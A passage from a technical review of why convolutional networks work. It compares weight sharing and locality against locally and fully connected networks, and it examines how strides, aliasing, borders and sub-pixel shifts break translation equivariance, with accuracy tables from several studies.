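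Allowing larger shifts did not narrow the gap. Pogodin and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 crops by adding a four-pixel border and cutting out a random 32×32 square, which allows 81 different crops. Filters more than eight pixels apart therefore never receive the same patch of the same picture. An eight-pixel border, which allows 289 crops, left a slightly larger gap of 3.8 points after 16 copies.

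### Sharing weights now and then

Pogodin and colleagues also restored weight sharing in another way. They paused training at intervals and set each filter's weights to the average over a group of positions, then let the weights diverge again as training resumed. The positions in a group were three apart in each direction. Right after averaging, each channel therefore had nine separate 3×3 filters, and a layer was equivariant only to shifts by multiples of three.

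| Network on ImageNet | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Convolutional | 63.5 |
| Locally connected, averaged after every batch | 61.7 |
| Locally connected, averaged every 10 batches | 59.3 |
| Locally connected, averaged every 100 batches | 54.5 |
| Locally connected, never averaged | 46.7 |

This is the most direct evidence for weight sharing on real photographs, because the wiring stays the same while accuracy rises steadily with the amount of sharing. Averaging after every batch recovered 15 of the 16.8 points, so the sharing does not have to be exact or extend to every position.

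Averaging came close to convolution only when positions varied in the training images. On CIFAR-10 without random crops, the convolutional network scored 84.1% and the locally connected one 67.2%, which rose only to 74.8% with averaging after every batch. With crops, averaging brought the locally connected network to within one percentage point of the convolutional one. Perhaps the crops made the nine separate filters similar to one another, which averaging could not do.

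### Why the gaps differ so much

Ten times as much training hardly changed the gap between Neyshabur's deep networks on CIFAR-10, so training length does not explain why these experiments disagree. The size and difficulty of the images matter, but gaps on CIFAR-10 alone range from about 2 to 17 points. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| CIFAR-10 comparison | Global pooling | Shifted or cropped training images | Convolutional | Locally connected | Gap |
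|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ott and colleagues | no | no | 67.1 | 64.7 | 2.4 |
| Ott and colleagues | no | yes, up to 20% | 77.3 | 73.2 | 4.2 |
| Neyshabur, deep, 4,000 epochs | no | yes | 89.8 | 86.1 | 3.7 |
| Pogodin and colleagues | yes | no | 84.1 | 67.2 | 16.8 |
| Pogodin and colleagues | yes | yes | 88.3 | 80.9 | 7.4 |

The large gaps are in residual networks, which normally end in global average pooling. Pooling suits a convolutional network because each channel detects the same pattern everywhere. In a locally connected network, a channel may detect an edge in one place and a patch of colour in another, so the average of its outputs means little. This fits Novak and colleagues' finding that weight sharing and pooling are most valuable together.

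Pooling may determine whether training on shifted images helps the locally connected or the convolutional network more. With pooling, the convolutional network is already largely invariant to shifts, so the locally connected one gains more. Without pooling, neither network is invariant at first, and the convolutional one learns invariance more easily. The studies in the table also differ in depth, width and training method, so this explanation is tentative.

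Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Weight-Sharing Regularization*, separated symmetry from locality by changing the images instead of the network. They moved each MNIST digit to a random position in an image that wraps around at the edges, and trained on 60% of the usual data. They also scrambled the pixels with one fixed reordering, either before or after the shift. Scrambling before the shift destroys the relation between neighbouring pixels but preserves the translation symmetry, because each scrambled picture still appears in all positions. Scrambling after the shift destroys the translation symmetry as well.

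| Network and images | Accuracy (%) | Test images whose predicted class changes with position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, intact | 98.82 | 0.0 |
| Convolutional, scrambled before the shift | 97.98 | 0.0 |
| Convolutional, scrambled after the shift | 71.32 | 85.7 |
| Fully connected, any of the three | 92.40 | 44.5 |

The convolutional network lost less than a point when neighbouring pixels were made unrelated, and it stayed well ahead of the fully connected network. When the symmetry was removed too, it fell far behind it. On this task, then, nearly all of the convolutional network's advantage came from equivariance with pooling rather than from the local structure of images.

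This is the reverse of Neyshabur's conclusion, largely because the tasks differ. The digits are placed at random positions with wrap-around, which exactly meets the assumptions of the equivariance argument, while the objects in CIFAR-10 tend to be near the centre. Handwritten digits are also easy enough that a network can probably recognise them from scattered pixels, whereas for photographs it may need to combine small neighbouring patterns into larger ones.

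### Sharing a few filters instead of one

Elsayed, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity*, designed a layer that covers the range between convolution and local connection. It learns K sets of filters, F₁ to F_K, and mixes them differently at each position:

F(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ(i, j) Fₖ

Here i and j are the row and column. The mixing weights wₖ(i, j) are positive and add up to 1 at each position. To limit the number of learned parameters, the layer computes these weights from one learned number per row and one per column for each set of filters. In a landscape, for example, the upper rows could give most weight to filters suited to sky and the lower rows to filters suited to ground.

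The number K is the rank of the layer. At rank 1, every position has the same filters, as in convolution. On a 32×32 feature map, the layer would need rank 1,024 to allow independent filters at every position. With 64 channels in and out, a 3×3 convolutional layer has 36,864 weights, a layer of rank 4 has about four times as many, and a locally connected layer has 37,748,736.

Elsayed and colleagues tested this layer in a network with three layers of 64 channels followed by global average pooling. They trained each network for 150 epochs without data augmentation and averaged the results over ten runs. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The CelebA images show celebrity faces with eyes and mouths in roughly the same places, and the networks classified them by gender. In most of the variants below, only the third layer differs from the ordinary network. Accuracies are in per cent.

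| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98.84 | 78.80 | 96.66 |
| Convolutional, first-layer bias varies with position | 99.37 | 80.94 | 97.08 |
| Convolutional, wider third layer | 99.10 | 82.40 | 97.20 |
| Low-rank third layer | 99.51 | 82.70 | 97.73 |
| Low-rank third layer, mixing depends on the image | 99.57 | 84.91 | 97.49 |
| Locally connected third layer | 99.10 | 71.86 | 97.31 |

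The low-rank layer beat convolution on all three datasets, and Elsayed and colleagues concluded that complete weight sharing may be too restrictive. The low-rank layer worked best as the last layer, where units already have large receptive fields. Fully removing weight sharing was also least harmful there. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 71.86% with a locally connected third layer and to 62.54% with a locally connected first layer. This agrees with Pogodin and colleagues' result on ImageNet. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, which occur everywhere, so learning separate filters for each position wastes the most data in those layers.

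Separate filters at each position worked well on datasets of aligned images. On CelebA, a locally connected third layer did better than a convolutional one, and the best rank for the low-rank layer was higher than on CIFAR-10. When Elsayed and colleagues placed the faces at random positions in larger images, the low-rank layer's accuracy fell. Martin and Pittman had seen signs of the same pattern in an experiment on centred characters.

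Much of the improvement may have come from information about position rather than from filters that differ between positions. A network that ends in global pooling retains little information about where a feature is. Letting only the first layer's bias vary with position, while all filters stayed shared, gave more than half of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and most of it on MNIST. Widening the convolutional layer until it had as many weights as the low-rank layer brought it within 0.3 points of that layer on CIFAR-10.

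The best result on CIFAR-10 came from a version in which a small network computes the mixing weights from each image. On the randomly placed faces, these weights moved with the face, and accuracy hardly changed. The filters in this version depend on what is at a position rather than on the position itself, so it is much closer to equivariance than the fixed mixture.

The case against full weight sharing was weaker on ImageNet. Elsayed and colleagues replaced the 3×3 convolutions in a 50-layer residual network with layers that relax weight sharing. Accuracy rose from 76.93% to 77.08% with fixed mixing weights and to 77.80% with image-dependent ones. An ordinary convolutional network with a matching number of weights reached 78.54%, so at this scale the extra weights were more useful as additional shared filters.

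### Starting from convolution and letting go

Another way to study weight sharing and locality is to remove both restrictions partway through training by converting a convolutional network into the equivalent fully connected one. The conversion leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but gradient descent can then change every weight separately and add connections between distant positions.

D'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues did this in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (2019). According to Elsayed and colleagues, the converted network ended up slightly more accurate than one that stayed convolutional. However, Ingrosso and Goldt reported in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) that ordinary training from random weights did not lead a fully connected network to convolutional solutions. The restrictions therefore seem to matter most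 early in training, when they lead the network to a good region of possible weights, after which it can do without them.

### Learning to be local

Neyshabur tried to get a fully connected network to find local connections by itself. The idea came from a principle called minimum description length, which favours the model that takes the fewest bits to write down. Neyshabur proved a bound of this kind on the gap between training error and error on new images. The main terms are

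√((kb + D) / 2m),

where m is the number of training images, k the number of different non-zero weights, b the number of bits per weight, and D the number of bits needed to describe which connections use which weight. Sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, have a small k. Weight sharing reduces k further but helps only if the pattern of sharing is simple, as in convolution, because otherwise D is large. This is why Neyshabur aimed for sparsity and left the learning of weight sharing to later work.

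The bound is only a guide, because it is too loose to predict the error rate. For the deep convolutional network, which has 1.45 million 16-bit weights and was trained on 50,000 images, the first term alone is about 15, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The training rule, β-LASSO, adds two operations to gradient descent. At each step, it moves every weight w a little towards zero, and then sets it to exactly zero if it is too small:

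w ← w − η(gradient + λ · sign(w))

w ← 0 if |w| < βλ

Here η is the learning rate, λ controls the strength of the penalty, and Neyshabur set β to 50. If λ is 0.00001, the second line removes every weight smaller than 0.0005. A removed weight comes back only if a single step makes it larger than this threshold. With η at 0.1, that takes a gradient of about 0.005, so weights that would make little difference to the error stay at zero.

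| Shallow network, 4,000 epochs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary training | 78.63 | 51.43 | 91.80 |
| Fully connected, penalty without threshold (β = 0) | 82.45 | 55.58 | 93.80 |
| Fully connected, β-LASSO (β = 50) | 85.19 | 59.56 | 94.07 |
| Locally connected, ordinary training | 85.86 | 62.03 | 93.98 |
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 87.05 | 62.51 | 93.38 |

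On CIFAR-10, β-LASSO brought the fully connected network's accuracy to within a percentage point of the locally connected network's. The first layer kept fewer non-zero weights than a locally connected layer has, and most of them lay in small regions of the image. Within each region, the filters took input from scattered pixels instead of all of them, perhaps because immediate neighbours are so similar. β-LASSO doesn't use the arrangement of pixels, so the network would have done equally well if the pixels of every image had been shuffled in the same way. The local structure must therefore have come from the images.

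This is good evidence that locality is useful for recognising photographs, since the training rule rewarded only sparsity and still produced local connections. The result took very long training, though. When Shakerinava and colleagues ran β-LASSO for 400 epochs in a similar set-up, it reached 71.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10, only about two points more than ordinary training.

### Learning to share

The regulariser of Shakerinava and colleagues rewards equal weights as well as zero ones. For a layer with d weights, they add to the training error a multiple of

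R(w) = (1/(d − 1)) · Σ |wᵢ − wⱼ|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of weights. Ordinary gradient descent would bring weights close together without making them equal, so each training step ends with a separate operation that can merge them. Shakerinava and colleagues describe it as a motion of particles on a line. Each weight moves towards the others, at a speed that depends on how many lie on either side, and weights that meet stick together and continue at their average speed.

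For example, suppose three weights start at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and move for 0.15 units of time. The lowest moves up at speed 1, the highest moves down at speed 1, and the middle one stays where it is. After 0.1 units, the lowest reaches 0.2 and merges with the middle one, and the pair then moves up at speed 0.5. The weights end at 0.225, 0.225 and 0.75. Two are now equal, and the sum has not changed.

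On the wrap-around digits, this penalty raised the accuracy of a fully connected network from 92.40% to 95.04%, compared with 93.57% for a penalty that favours only zeros. The network also became more invariant, with the predicted class changing with position for 31.6% of images instead of 44.5%. The convolutional network was completely invariant and reached 98.82% accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, adding a learned weight-sharing penalty to a sparsity penalty made almost no difference to accuracy. Accuracy was 73.50% with the sharing penalty, 73.66% with the sparsity penalty and 73.75% with both, compared with 69.20% for ordinary training and 81.85% for a convolutional network. Without error bars, the differences among the three penalised results are too small to interpret. Some first-layer filters looked like shifted copies of one another, but the penalty does not favour convolution's regular pattern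 over other patterns of equal weights. Neyshabur's bound suggests that irregular sharing helps much less than regular sharing.

### Which property of images makes filters local?

Ingrosso and Goldt found a task in which a fully connected network develops convolution-like filters under ordinary training, with no penalty. Each image is made from a smooth random Gaussian pattern, with the same statistics at every position, which is passed through an S-shaped function that pushes the pixels towards two extreme values. A stronger push makes the edges between light and dark regions sharper. The network has to tell images with large regions from images with small ones.

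With 28×28 images and 100 hidden units, the network was right more than 98% of the time. About half of its units had become local, with large weights only in a small part of the image, and the rest had wave-like weights that covered the whole image. In a similar experiment, the local units were spread across the image and their weights had nearly the same shape, much like the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The fully connected network had thus learned both locality and approximate weight sharing.

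Ingrosso and Goldt then replaced the images with Gaussian ones that had the same correlations between every pair of pixels but no sharp edges. The network did almost as well, but none of its units became local. In these images, the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance between them, so pairwise correlations cannot make a unit concentrate on one region. The patterns that best summarise such correlations are waves across the whole image. Edges involve relations among more than two pixels, and in a simplified model with a single unit, Ingrosso and Goldt traced the local weights to relations among four pixels.

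Natural photographs have sharp edges too, which may be why β-LASSO found local filters. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) uses real images to support the connection. Iterative magnitude pruning trains a network, deletes its smallest weights and repeats. It leaves local receptive fields in fully connected networks without any penalty on the weights. In ImageNet photographs reduced to 32×32 pixels, the pairwise correlations alone again give wave-like patterns that are not local.

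The artificial task also suggests why fully connected networks seldom learn this structure from standard datasets. Ingrosso and Goldt found that relations among four pixels are hard to estimate from few examples. One of their experiments used 40 million 400-pixel training images, 800 times as many as CIFAR-10 has. A fully connected network would need all these images to learn the structure that is built into a convolutional network.

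## Are trained convolutional networks really equivariant?

Exact translation equivariance requires a stride of one in every layer and borders that wrap around, and few networks that classify photographs meet both conditions. Shifting a photograph by a single pixel, too little for people to notice, sometimes changes the class that a trained network assigns to it. If networks generalise well despite such failures, equivariance may explain less of their success than is usually assumed. Researchers can test this more directly by repairing the failures and measuring whether a more equivariant network is also more accurate on new images.

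### Strides

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses an eight-pixel signal and a max-pooling layer to show how a stride above one breaks equivariance. The layer replaces each pair of neighbouring values with the larger one. Max pooling with a stride of two is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result. The signal in the table wraps around.

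| Step | Original | Shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Larger of each pixel and its right neighbour | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
| Every second value | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |

Taking the maximum is equivariant, since the second row on the right is the second row on the left shifted by one position. Skipping positions breaks this equivariance. Global average pooling does not fix this, because the two outputs have different averages.

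Shifting the input by two pixels would have moved the output by exactly one place. A layer with stride s is guaranteed to be equivariant only to shifts by multiples of s. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021) point out in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* that, for images, this covers only one shift in s². Strides in successive layers multiply, so five layers with a stride of two leave only multiples of 32. Zhang measured this in a network with five such pooling layers, using CIFAR-10 images that wrap around at the edges. Every layer before the first subsampling step was perfectly equivariant, and each pooling layer doubled the spacing between shifts that preserved exact equivariance. After the last pooling layer, equivariance was guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, which return a 32×32 image to its original position.

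### One-pixel shifts of real photographs

The loss of a guarantee does not show how often a network's answer changes in practice. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured this for six trained networks and 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet. Most of these networks take images of 224×224 pixels. The researchers produced pairs of nearly identical images in four ways:

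- Crop: cut a random square out of the photograph, scale it to the required size, and shift the square diagonally by one pixel.
- Black background: shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random on a black image, and move it by one pixel.
- Filled background: do the same, but fill the background with colours taken from nearby parts of the photograph.
- Resizing: leave the small photograph where it is on the black image and change its size by one pixel.

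With some of these protocols, the network's top prediction changed for almost 30% of the photographs. Crops had much less effect. The table shows how often, in per cent, the top prediction changed for five of the networks, from two software libraries.

| Network | Crop | Black background |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5 | 11 |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6 | 18 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14 | 29 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6 | 20 |
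| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 7 | 19 |

The predictions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on crops changed more than twice as often in one library's version as in the other's, so the architecture alone does not determine how often predictions change. The sixth network, InceptionResNetV2, has strides that multiply to 60, so exact invariance holds for only 1 in 3,600 (60²) possible shifts.

Sensitivity to small shifts grows with depth in the network. Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the responses of intermediate layers and tested these classifiers with the crop protocol. A one-pixel shift changed the classifier's answer less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for later ones.

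The highest rates come from small photographs surrounded by black, which are unlike the crops the networks were trained on. Azulay and Weiss answer this objection by distinguishing full invariance, which holds for every possible pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns similar to those in the training set. Equivariance followed by global pooling would guarantee full invariance, and even the lower rates show that these networks do not have it.

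Their further tests suggest that the networks had learned partial invariance from the training images. When the photograph on the black background was about 220 pixels across, close to the size used in training, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for 100-pixel photographs in the more modern networks. Similarly, in the crop protocol, the rate was close to zero for photographs that closely resembled some of the training images and close to 30% for those that did not. Photographs of the same kind of subject in ImageNet tend to be framed alike. Nearly all of the Tibetan terriers, for example, appear in centred close-ups of the face, so a network can classify the training images correctly without giving stable answers for a terrier in the distance.

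The objection therefore has some merit. The crop rates of 5% to 14% are the relevant ones for judging generalisation to new images from the same source.

### Aliasing

Azulay and Weiss trace the problem to the sampling theorem of signal processing. Any signal is a sum of waves, and evenly spaced samples are enough to reconstruct it only if each period of the fastest wave contains at least two samples. A feature map sampled with a stride of two should therefore contain no waves with periods shorter than four pixels.

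The map of maxima in the example, 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, breaks this rule. It is the sum of a constant 0.75, a wave with a period of four pixels, and a wave that is −0.25 at even positions and 0.25 at odd positions. Sampling only the even or only the odd positions makes this last wave look like a change in overall brightness, a distortion called aliasing. The average falls to 0.5 for the even positions and rises to 1 for the odd positions.

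If a feature map r has no waves that are too fast, we can reconstruct its value at any position x from its values at the sampled positions xᵢ:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Here B is a fixed function that interpolates between samples. Adding up both sides over all positions gives

Σₓ r(x) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

where K is the sum of B over all positions. The left-hand side does not change when the image shifts, so the sum over the sampled positions does not change either. Global average pooling then gives an invariant result in spite of the stride. By contrast, a detector that responds only when a pattern is exactly in the centre of its receptive field produces a single sharp spike, which a stride of two can miss altogether.

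The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before sampling it. In the example, a blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ removes the alternating wave. The table shows the result of applying this blur to the map of maxima, keeping every second value, and then applying a step from the next layer, which adds a bias of −0.8 and applies ReLU.

| Step | Original | Shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
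| Blurred, every second value | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| With bias −0.8 and ReLU | 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0 |

The blur makes the averages equal, but ReLU then makes them differ again because it cuts off signals abruptly, which creates new high frequencies. A later blur cannot remove their effect because the stride has already discarded the positions it skipped. In a similar example from Azulay and Weiss, blurring before each stride would guarantee invariance in a linear network, but with ReLU, invariance also depends on the learned weights and biases.

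### Borders

Image borders can reveal an object's position even if every stride is one. Most networks pad images with zeros. With this padding, a filter that copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour, y(j) = x(j + 1), shifts a single white pixel one place to the left. The pixel stays inside the feature map if it started at the right-hand end, but is lost if it started at the left-hand end. Global max pooling then gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the network's output depends on where the pixel was.

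Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network to tell whether the same image patch was in the top-left or bottom-right corner. The network had only one 5×5 filter, followed by ReLU and global max pooling. A translation-invariant network could do no better than chance on this task, but this one was right every time.

In deeper networks, the effect reaches far from the border. Kayhan and van Gemert shrank ImageNet photographs to 56×56 pixels, placed each one in either of two opposite corners of a black square, and surrounded the square with a black margin. An 18-layer residual network could still distinguish the corners when the margin was 128 pixels wide. No pixel in an ordinary 224×224 image is more than 112 pixels from a border, so such a network can use absolute position anywhere in the image. Networks trained to distinguish the corners did best,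 but filters trained only to classify ImageNet photographs also carried information about position further from the border than random filters did. The experiment doesn't measure how much networks rely on border effects to recognise objects.

One remedy is to widen the padding until every filter weight is applied to every pixel. The feature map then becomes slightly larger than its input, and the copied pixel in the example lands on one of the extra positions. Kayhan and van Gemert report that this improves accuracy, especially with small training sets, where a stronger inductive bias should help most. But Elsayed and colleagues improved accuracy by adding information about position, so such information is not always harmful.

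### Final layers and learned invariance

The older networks AlexNet and VGG16, like the zip-code network of Le Cun and colleagues, have no global pooling before their final layers, so their design does not guarantee invariance. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) tested how well these and other networks recognise images at positions not used in training. They trained the networks on images shrunk to 50×50 pixels and placed at the left edge of a black 224×224 canvas, then tested them on the same images all over the canvas.

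When trained from random weights, AlexNet and VGG16 did no better than chance at new positions on any of five datasets. Adding global average pooling raised VGG16's accuracy to about 98%. ResNet-50 did poorly even though it already has global average pooling. Its accuracy formed a checkerboard pattern across the canvas, which suggests that its strides caused the problem. DenseNet-121, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly, was the only network that did well on most of the datasets.

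All the networks did better if they had first trained on ImageNet. For handwritten letters, this raised VGG16's accuracy across the canvas from 5%, close to chance, to 84%. Training first on simpler images also helped if each one appeared all over the canvas. After training on letters at all positions, VGG16 could learn digits at one position and recognise them across the canvas with 96.8% accuracy. When Biscione and Bowers instead confined each letter to one of nine regions, the network recognised it only in that region, even though the letters together covered the canvas.

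Further training could also destroy the invariance. Biscione and Bowers trained networks to recognise images of three-dimensional objects at all positions with at least 95% accuracy, then continued the training with the same objects at a single position. Accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.56%. They attribute the loss to the new training overwriting the weights that had made the networks invariant. Further training could not remove invariance that followed from the architecture.

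### Shifts smaller than a pixel

Objects in front of a camera can move by fractions of a pixel. *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2022) illustrates why this matters with an edge between a dark and a light area. If the edge lies exactly between two pixels, a camera might record 0, 0, 1, 1. If the edge moves right by half a pixel, the camera records 0, 0, 0.5, 1. Now take a filter that doubles the difference between neighbouring pixels, with a bias of −1 and ReLU. It responds to the first edge with 2 − 1 = 1. The second edge is split into two half-sized steps, and each gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the filter does not detect it.

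This layer has a stride of one, and borders do not cause the failure. Recording the scene as pixels discards some of its detail, so no network can be exactly equivariant to every continuous movement. McGreivy and Hakim would therefore reserve the term "translation equivariance" for continuous movements and use "shift equivariance" for movements by whole pixels.

### Repairing the network

Zhang's repair adds a fixed blur just before a layer skips positions. He measured consistency, or how often a network assigns the same class to two randomly shifted copies of an image. For nine networks on ImageNet, the strongest blur raised consistency by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points. ResNet-50's consistency rose from 89.2% to 91.3%. The repair is only partial, as the ReLU example would suggest. Azulay and Weiss tested blurred networks with small photographs on a black background and found that a one-pixel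 shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. In Biscione and Bowers' experiments with large shifts, blurring and wider padding each helped only slightly.

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, instead have the layer select which positions to keep based on their values. With a stride of two, a one-dimensional signal has two grids, the even positions and the odd ones. Shifting the signal by one pixel swaps the values on the two grids. If the layer always keeps the grid with the larger sum of squares, it keeps the same values before and after the shift. In Zhang's example, the original map has 1 1 1 1 on the odd grid and 0 1 0 1 on the even grid, so the layer keeps the odd grid. In the shifted map, 1 1 1 1 is on the even grid, so the layer keeps that one. With a stride of two, an image has four grids, and the same rule applies.

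With wrap-around images and global average pooling, the adaptive grid gave 100% consistency on CIFAR-10, even before training. Consistency stayed at 100% when Chaman and Dokmanić turned the test images upside down to make them unlike the training set, whereas an ordinary network trained on shifted images fell from 97.8% to 84.9%. Borders still caused errors. With zero padding and randomly cropped test images, the adaptive grid raised the consistency of an 18-layer residual network only from 90.8% to 95.1%. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) adds that the layer's output always moves when the input does, but how far it moves depends on which grid the layer selects, so the layer is not equivariant in the usual sense. Global average pooling removes this difference.

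Alias-free networks can also handle shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, whereas the sharp corner in ReLU can create waves of unlimited frequency. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) therefore uses polynomials as activation functions. Its network is provably invariant to fractional shifts and achieves competitive accuracy on ImageNet. The proof concerns shifts of the smooth signal that the pixels represent, not of the original scene with all its detail, so it does not contradict McGreivy and Hakim.

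*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) introduces a more recent method, which summarises a feature map by how strongly it overlaps with a set of smooth patterns. The patterns are centred on the map's largest value, so they move with the image. Singh and colleagues prove that the summary does not change under wrap-around shifts, and report 100% consistency and improved accuracy on three collections of small images.

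In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) kept VGG16's trained convolutional layers and replaced only the large fully connected layers at the end with global average pooling and one small layer. This cut the number of weights to train from 5.2 million to 82,080. On 160 ImageNet classes, average accuracy over shifts of up to 50 pixels rose from 64% to 66.4%, and the average drop in accuracy from centred images shrank from 9 points to 6. The remaining errors rose and fell at regular intervals as the image moved. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling window's width, as expected from the stride.

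Accuracy on centred images, calculated by adding the average loss of accuracy to the average accuracy, was about 73% before the change and 72% after it. The change made the network more stable without making it more accurate on centred images.

### Does more equivariance bring more accuracy?

Stability alone does not make a network accurate. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) gives the extreme example of a network that always outputs zero, which is perfectly invariant but useless. To test whether equivariance helps a network generalise, we need to compare accuracy on unshifted test images before and after a repair. The table gives these accuracies for CIFAR-10, in per cent. Zhang's repair is a strong blur, and Chaman and Dokmanić's is an adaptive grid with a slight blur.

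| Repair and network | Shifted training images | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, VGG | no | 91.6 → 93.0 | 88.1 → 98.1 |
| Zhang, VGG | yes | 93.4 → 93.2 | 96.6 → 98.8 |
| Zhang, DenseNet | no | 93.0 → 94.5 | 94.8 → 98.8 |
| Zhang, DenseNet | yes | 94.4 → 94.5 | 97.7 → 98.9 |
| Chaman and Dokmanić, ResNet-18 | no | 92.0 → 94.5 | 90.9 → 100 |
| Chaman and Dokmanić, ResNet-18 | yes | 94.3 → 94.6 | 97.8 → 100 |
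| Chaman and Dokmanić, ResNet-50 | no | 90.1 → 93.8 | 89.0 → 100 |
| Chaman and Dokmanić, ResNet-50 | yes | 94.8 → 94.4 | 97.6 → 100 |

When networks were trained without shifted images, the repairs raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.7 points. When training included shifted images, the repairs still improved stability, but accuracy rose or fell by less than half a point. Chaman and Dokmanić regard the differences in their results as training noise. Shifted training images and built-in symmetry therefore seem to provide much the same benefit, as Mei and colleagues proved for kernel methods.

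The gains without shifted images may not come from equivariance, because blurring has other effects. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) point out that aliasing can corrupt useful features, and that a blur can also smooth the nonlinear function or enlarge receptive fields. They added blurs only where a network cannot learn its own, such as at 1×1 filters with a stride of two, which cannot average neighbouring positions. This improved accuracy on ordinary test images, and more so on corrupted ones, but adding blurs where they were not needed lowered it.

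The adaptive grid is a cleaner test, because it can make a network invariant without blur. On its own, it raised the accuracy of Chaman and Dokmanić's ResNet-18 from 92.0% to 94.0%. A rule that kept the grid with the smallest sum of squares did almost as well, so the gain does not depend on keeping the strongest responses. These results are good evidence that equivariance itself improves generalisation when the training images are not shifted.

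On ImageNet, where standard training already includes random crops, Zhang's strongest blur raised accuracy by between 0.03 and 1.6 points. The accuracy gains did not track the gains in consistency. For AlexNet, three increasingly strong blurs raised consistency by 3.2, 4.0 and 4.3 points, but accuracy by 0.7, 0.4 and 0.03. Mouton and colleagues found a similar trade-off with larger pooling windows, which made networks more invariant but less accurate on new images. In both cases, the extra smoothing may have removed useful detail.

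Removing strides avoids that problem. Azulay and Weiss removed them from a small network on CIFAR-10, and the network became perfectly invariant but was about as accurate as the version with strides, at around 80%. Similarly, *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) removed aliasing from a transformer, a type of network that relies mainly on attention instead of convolution. The transformer's consistency on ImageNet rose from 83.7% to 99.2%, but its accuracy rose only from 70.4% to 70.5%.

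Accuracy can rise much less than stability because an unstable answer can still be right. A shift may also change a wrong answer into a right one or into another wrong one, so making a network's answers agree across shifts may not make many more of them correct. Ordinary test images also show objects in much the same positions as the training images, and networks are already fairly stable at those positions.

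These repairs are made to networks that already share their weights and give the same answer to most shifted images. Their effect is therefore the benefit of going from approximate to exact equivariance, not the benefit of weight sharing as a whole, and it is small when the training images are shifted. Approximate equivariance may provide most of the benefit of weight sharing, as Pogodin and colleagues' results with averaged filters on ImageNet suggest.

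## Does it matter more that whole images shift or that their parts do?

The fixes that make networks more equivariant address shifts of the whole image, but photographs of the same kind of object differ in more than the object's position. A dog can turn its head or lift a paw, which moves some parts of the picture relative to others. When one part moves on its own, that is a local translation, and a smooth combination of many local translations is a deformation.

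Parts can move in far more ways than whole images can shift. A 32×32 image that wraps around at the edges has 1,024 shifts. If the image has 16 parts and each can be in any of nine positions, there are 9¹⁶ arrangements, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. No training set could include more than a tiny fraction of them. Le Cun and colleagues had this kind of variation in mind when they defended weight sharing in 1989.

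### How a network can tolerate moving parts

Suppose an object in a long one-dimensional signal consists of a part A and a part B three places to its right. Here are three small networks that could detect it, all with shared filters:

- The first has one long filter that responds only if A and B are exactly three places apart, followed by global max pooling.
- The second has a short filter for each part. It pools each feature map over the whole signal and checks that both parts are present.
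- The third has the same short filters, but replaces each response with the maximum over three neighbouring positions. A second-layer filter then looks for an A response with a B response three places to its right, and global max pooling comes last.

| Network | B three places to the right | B five places to the right | B three places to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long filter, global pooling | detected | missed | missed |
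| Short filters, global pooling | detected | detected | detected |
| Short filters, local pooling, second filter, global pooling | detected | detected | missed |

All three networks are invariant to shifts of the whole signal. The first fails to detect the object if one part moves relative to the other. The second does not distinguish the object from its mirror image, because global pooling discards the arrangement of the parts along with their position. The third detects the object only when B is one to five places to the right of the other part, because local pooling lets each part move one place either way.

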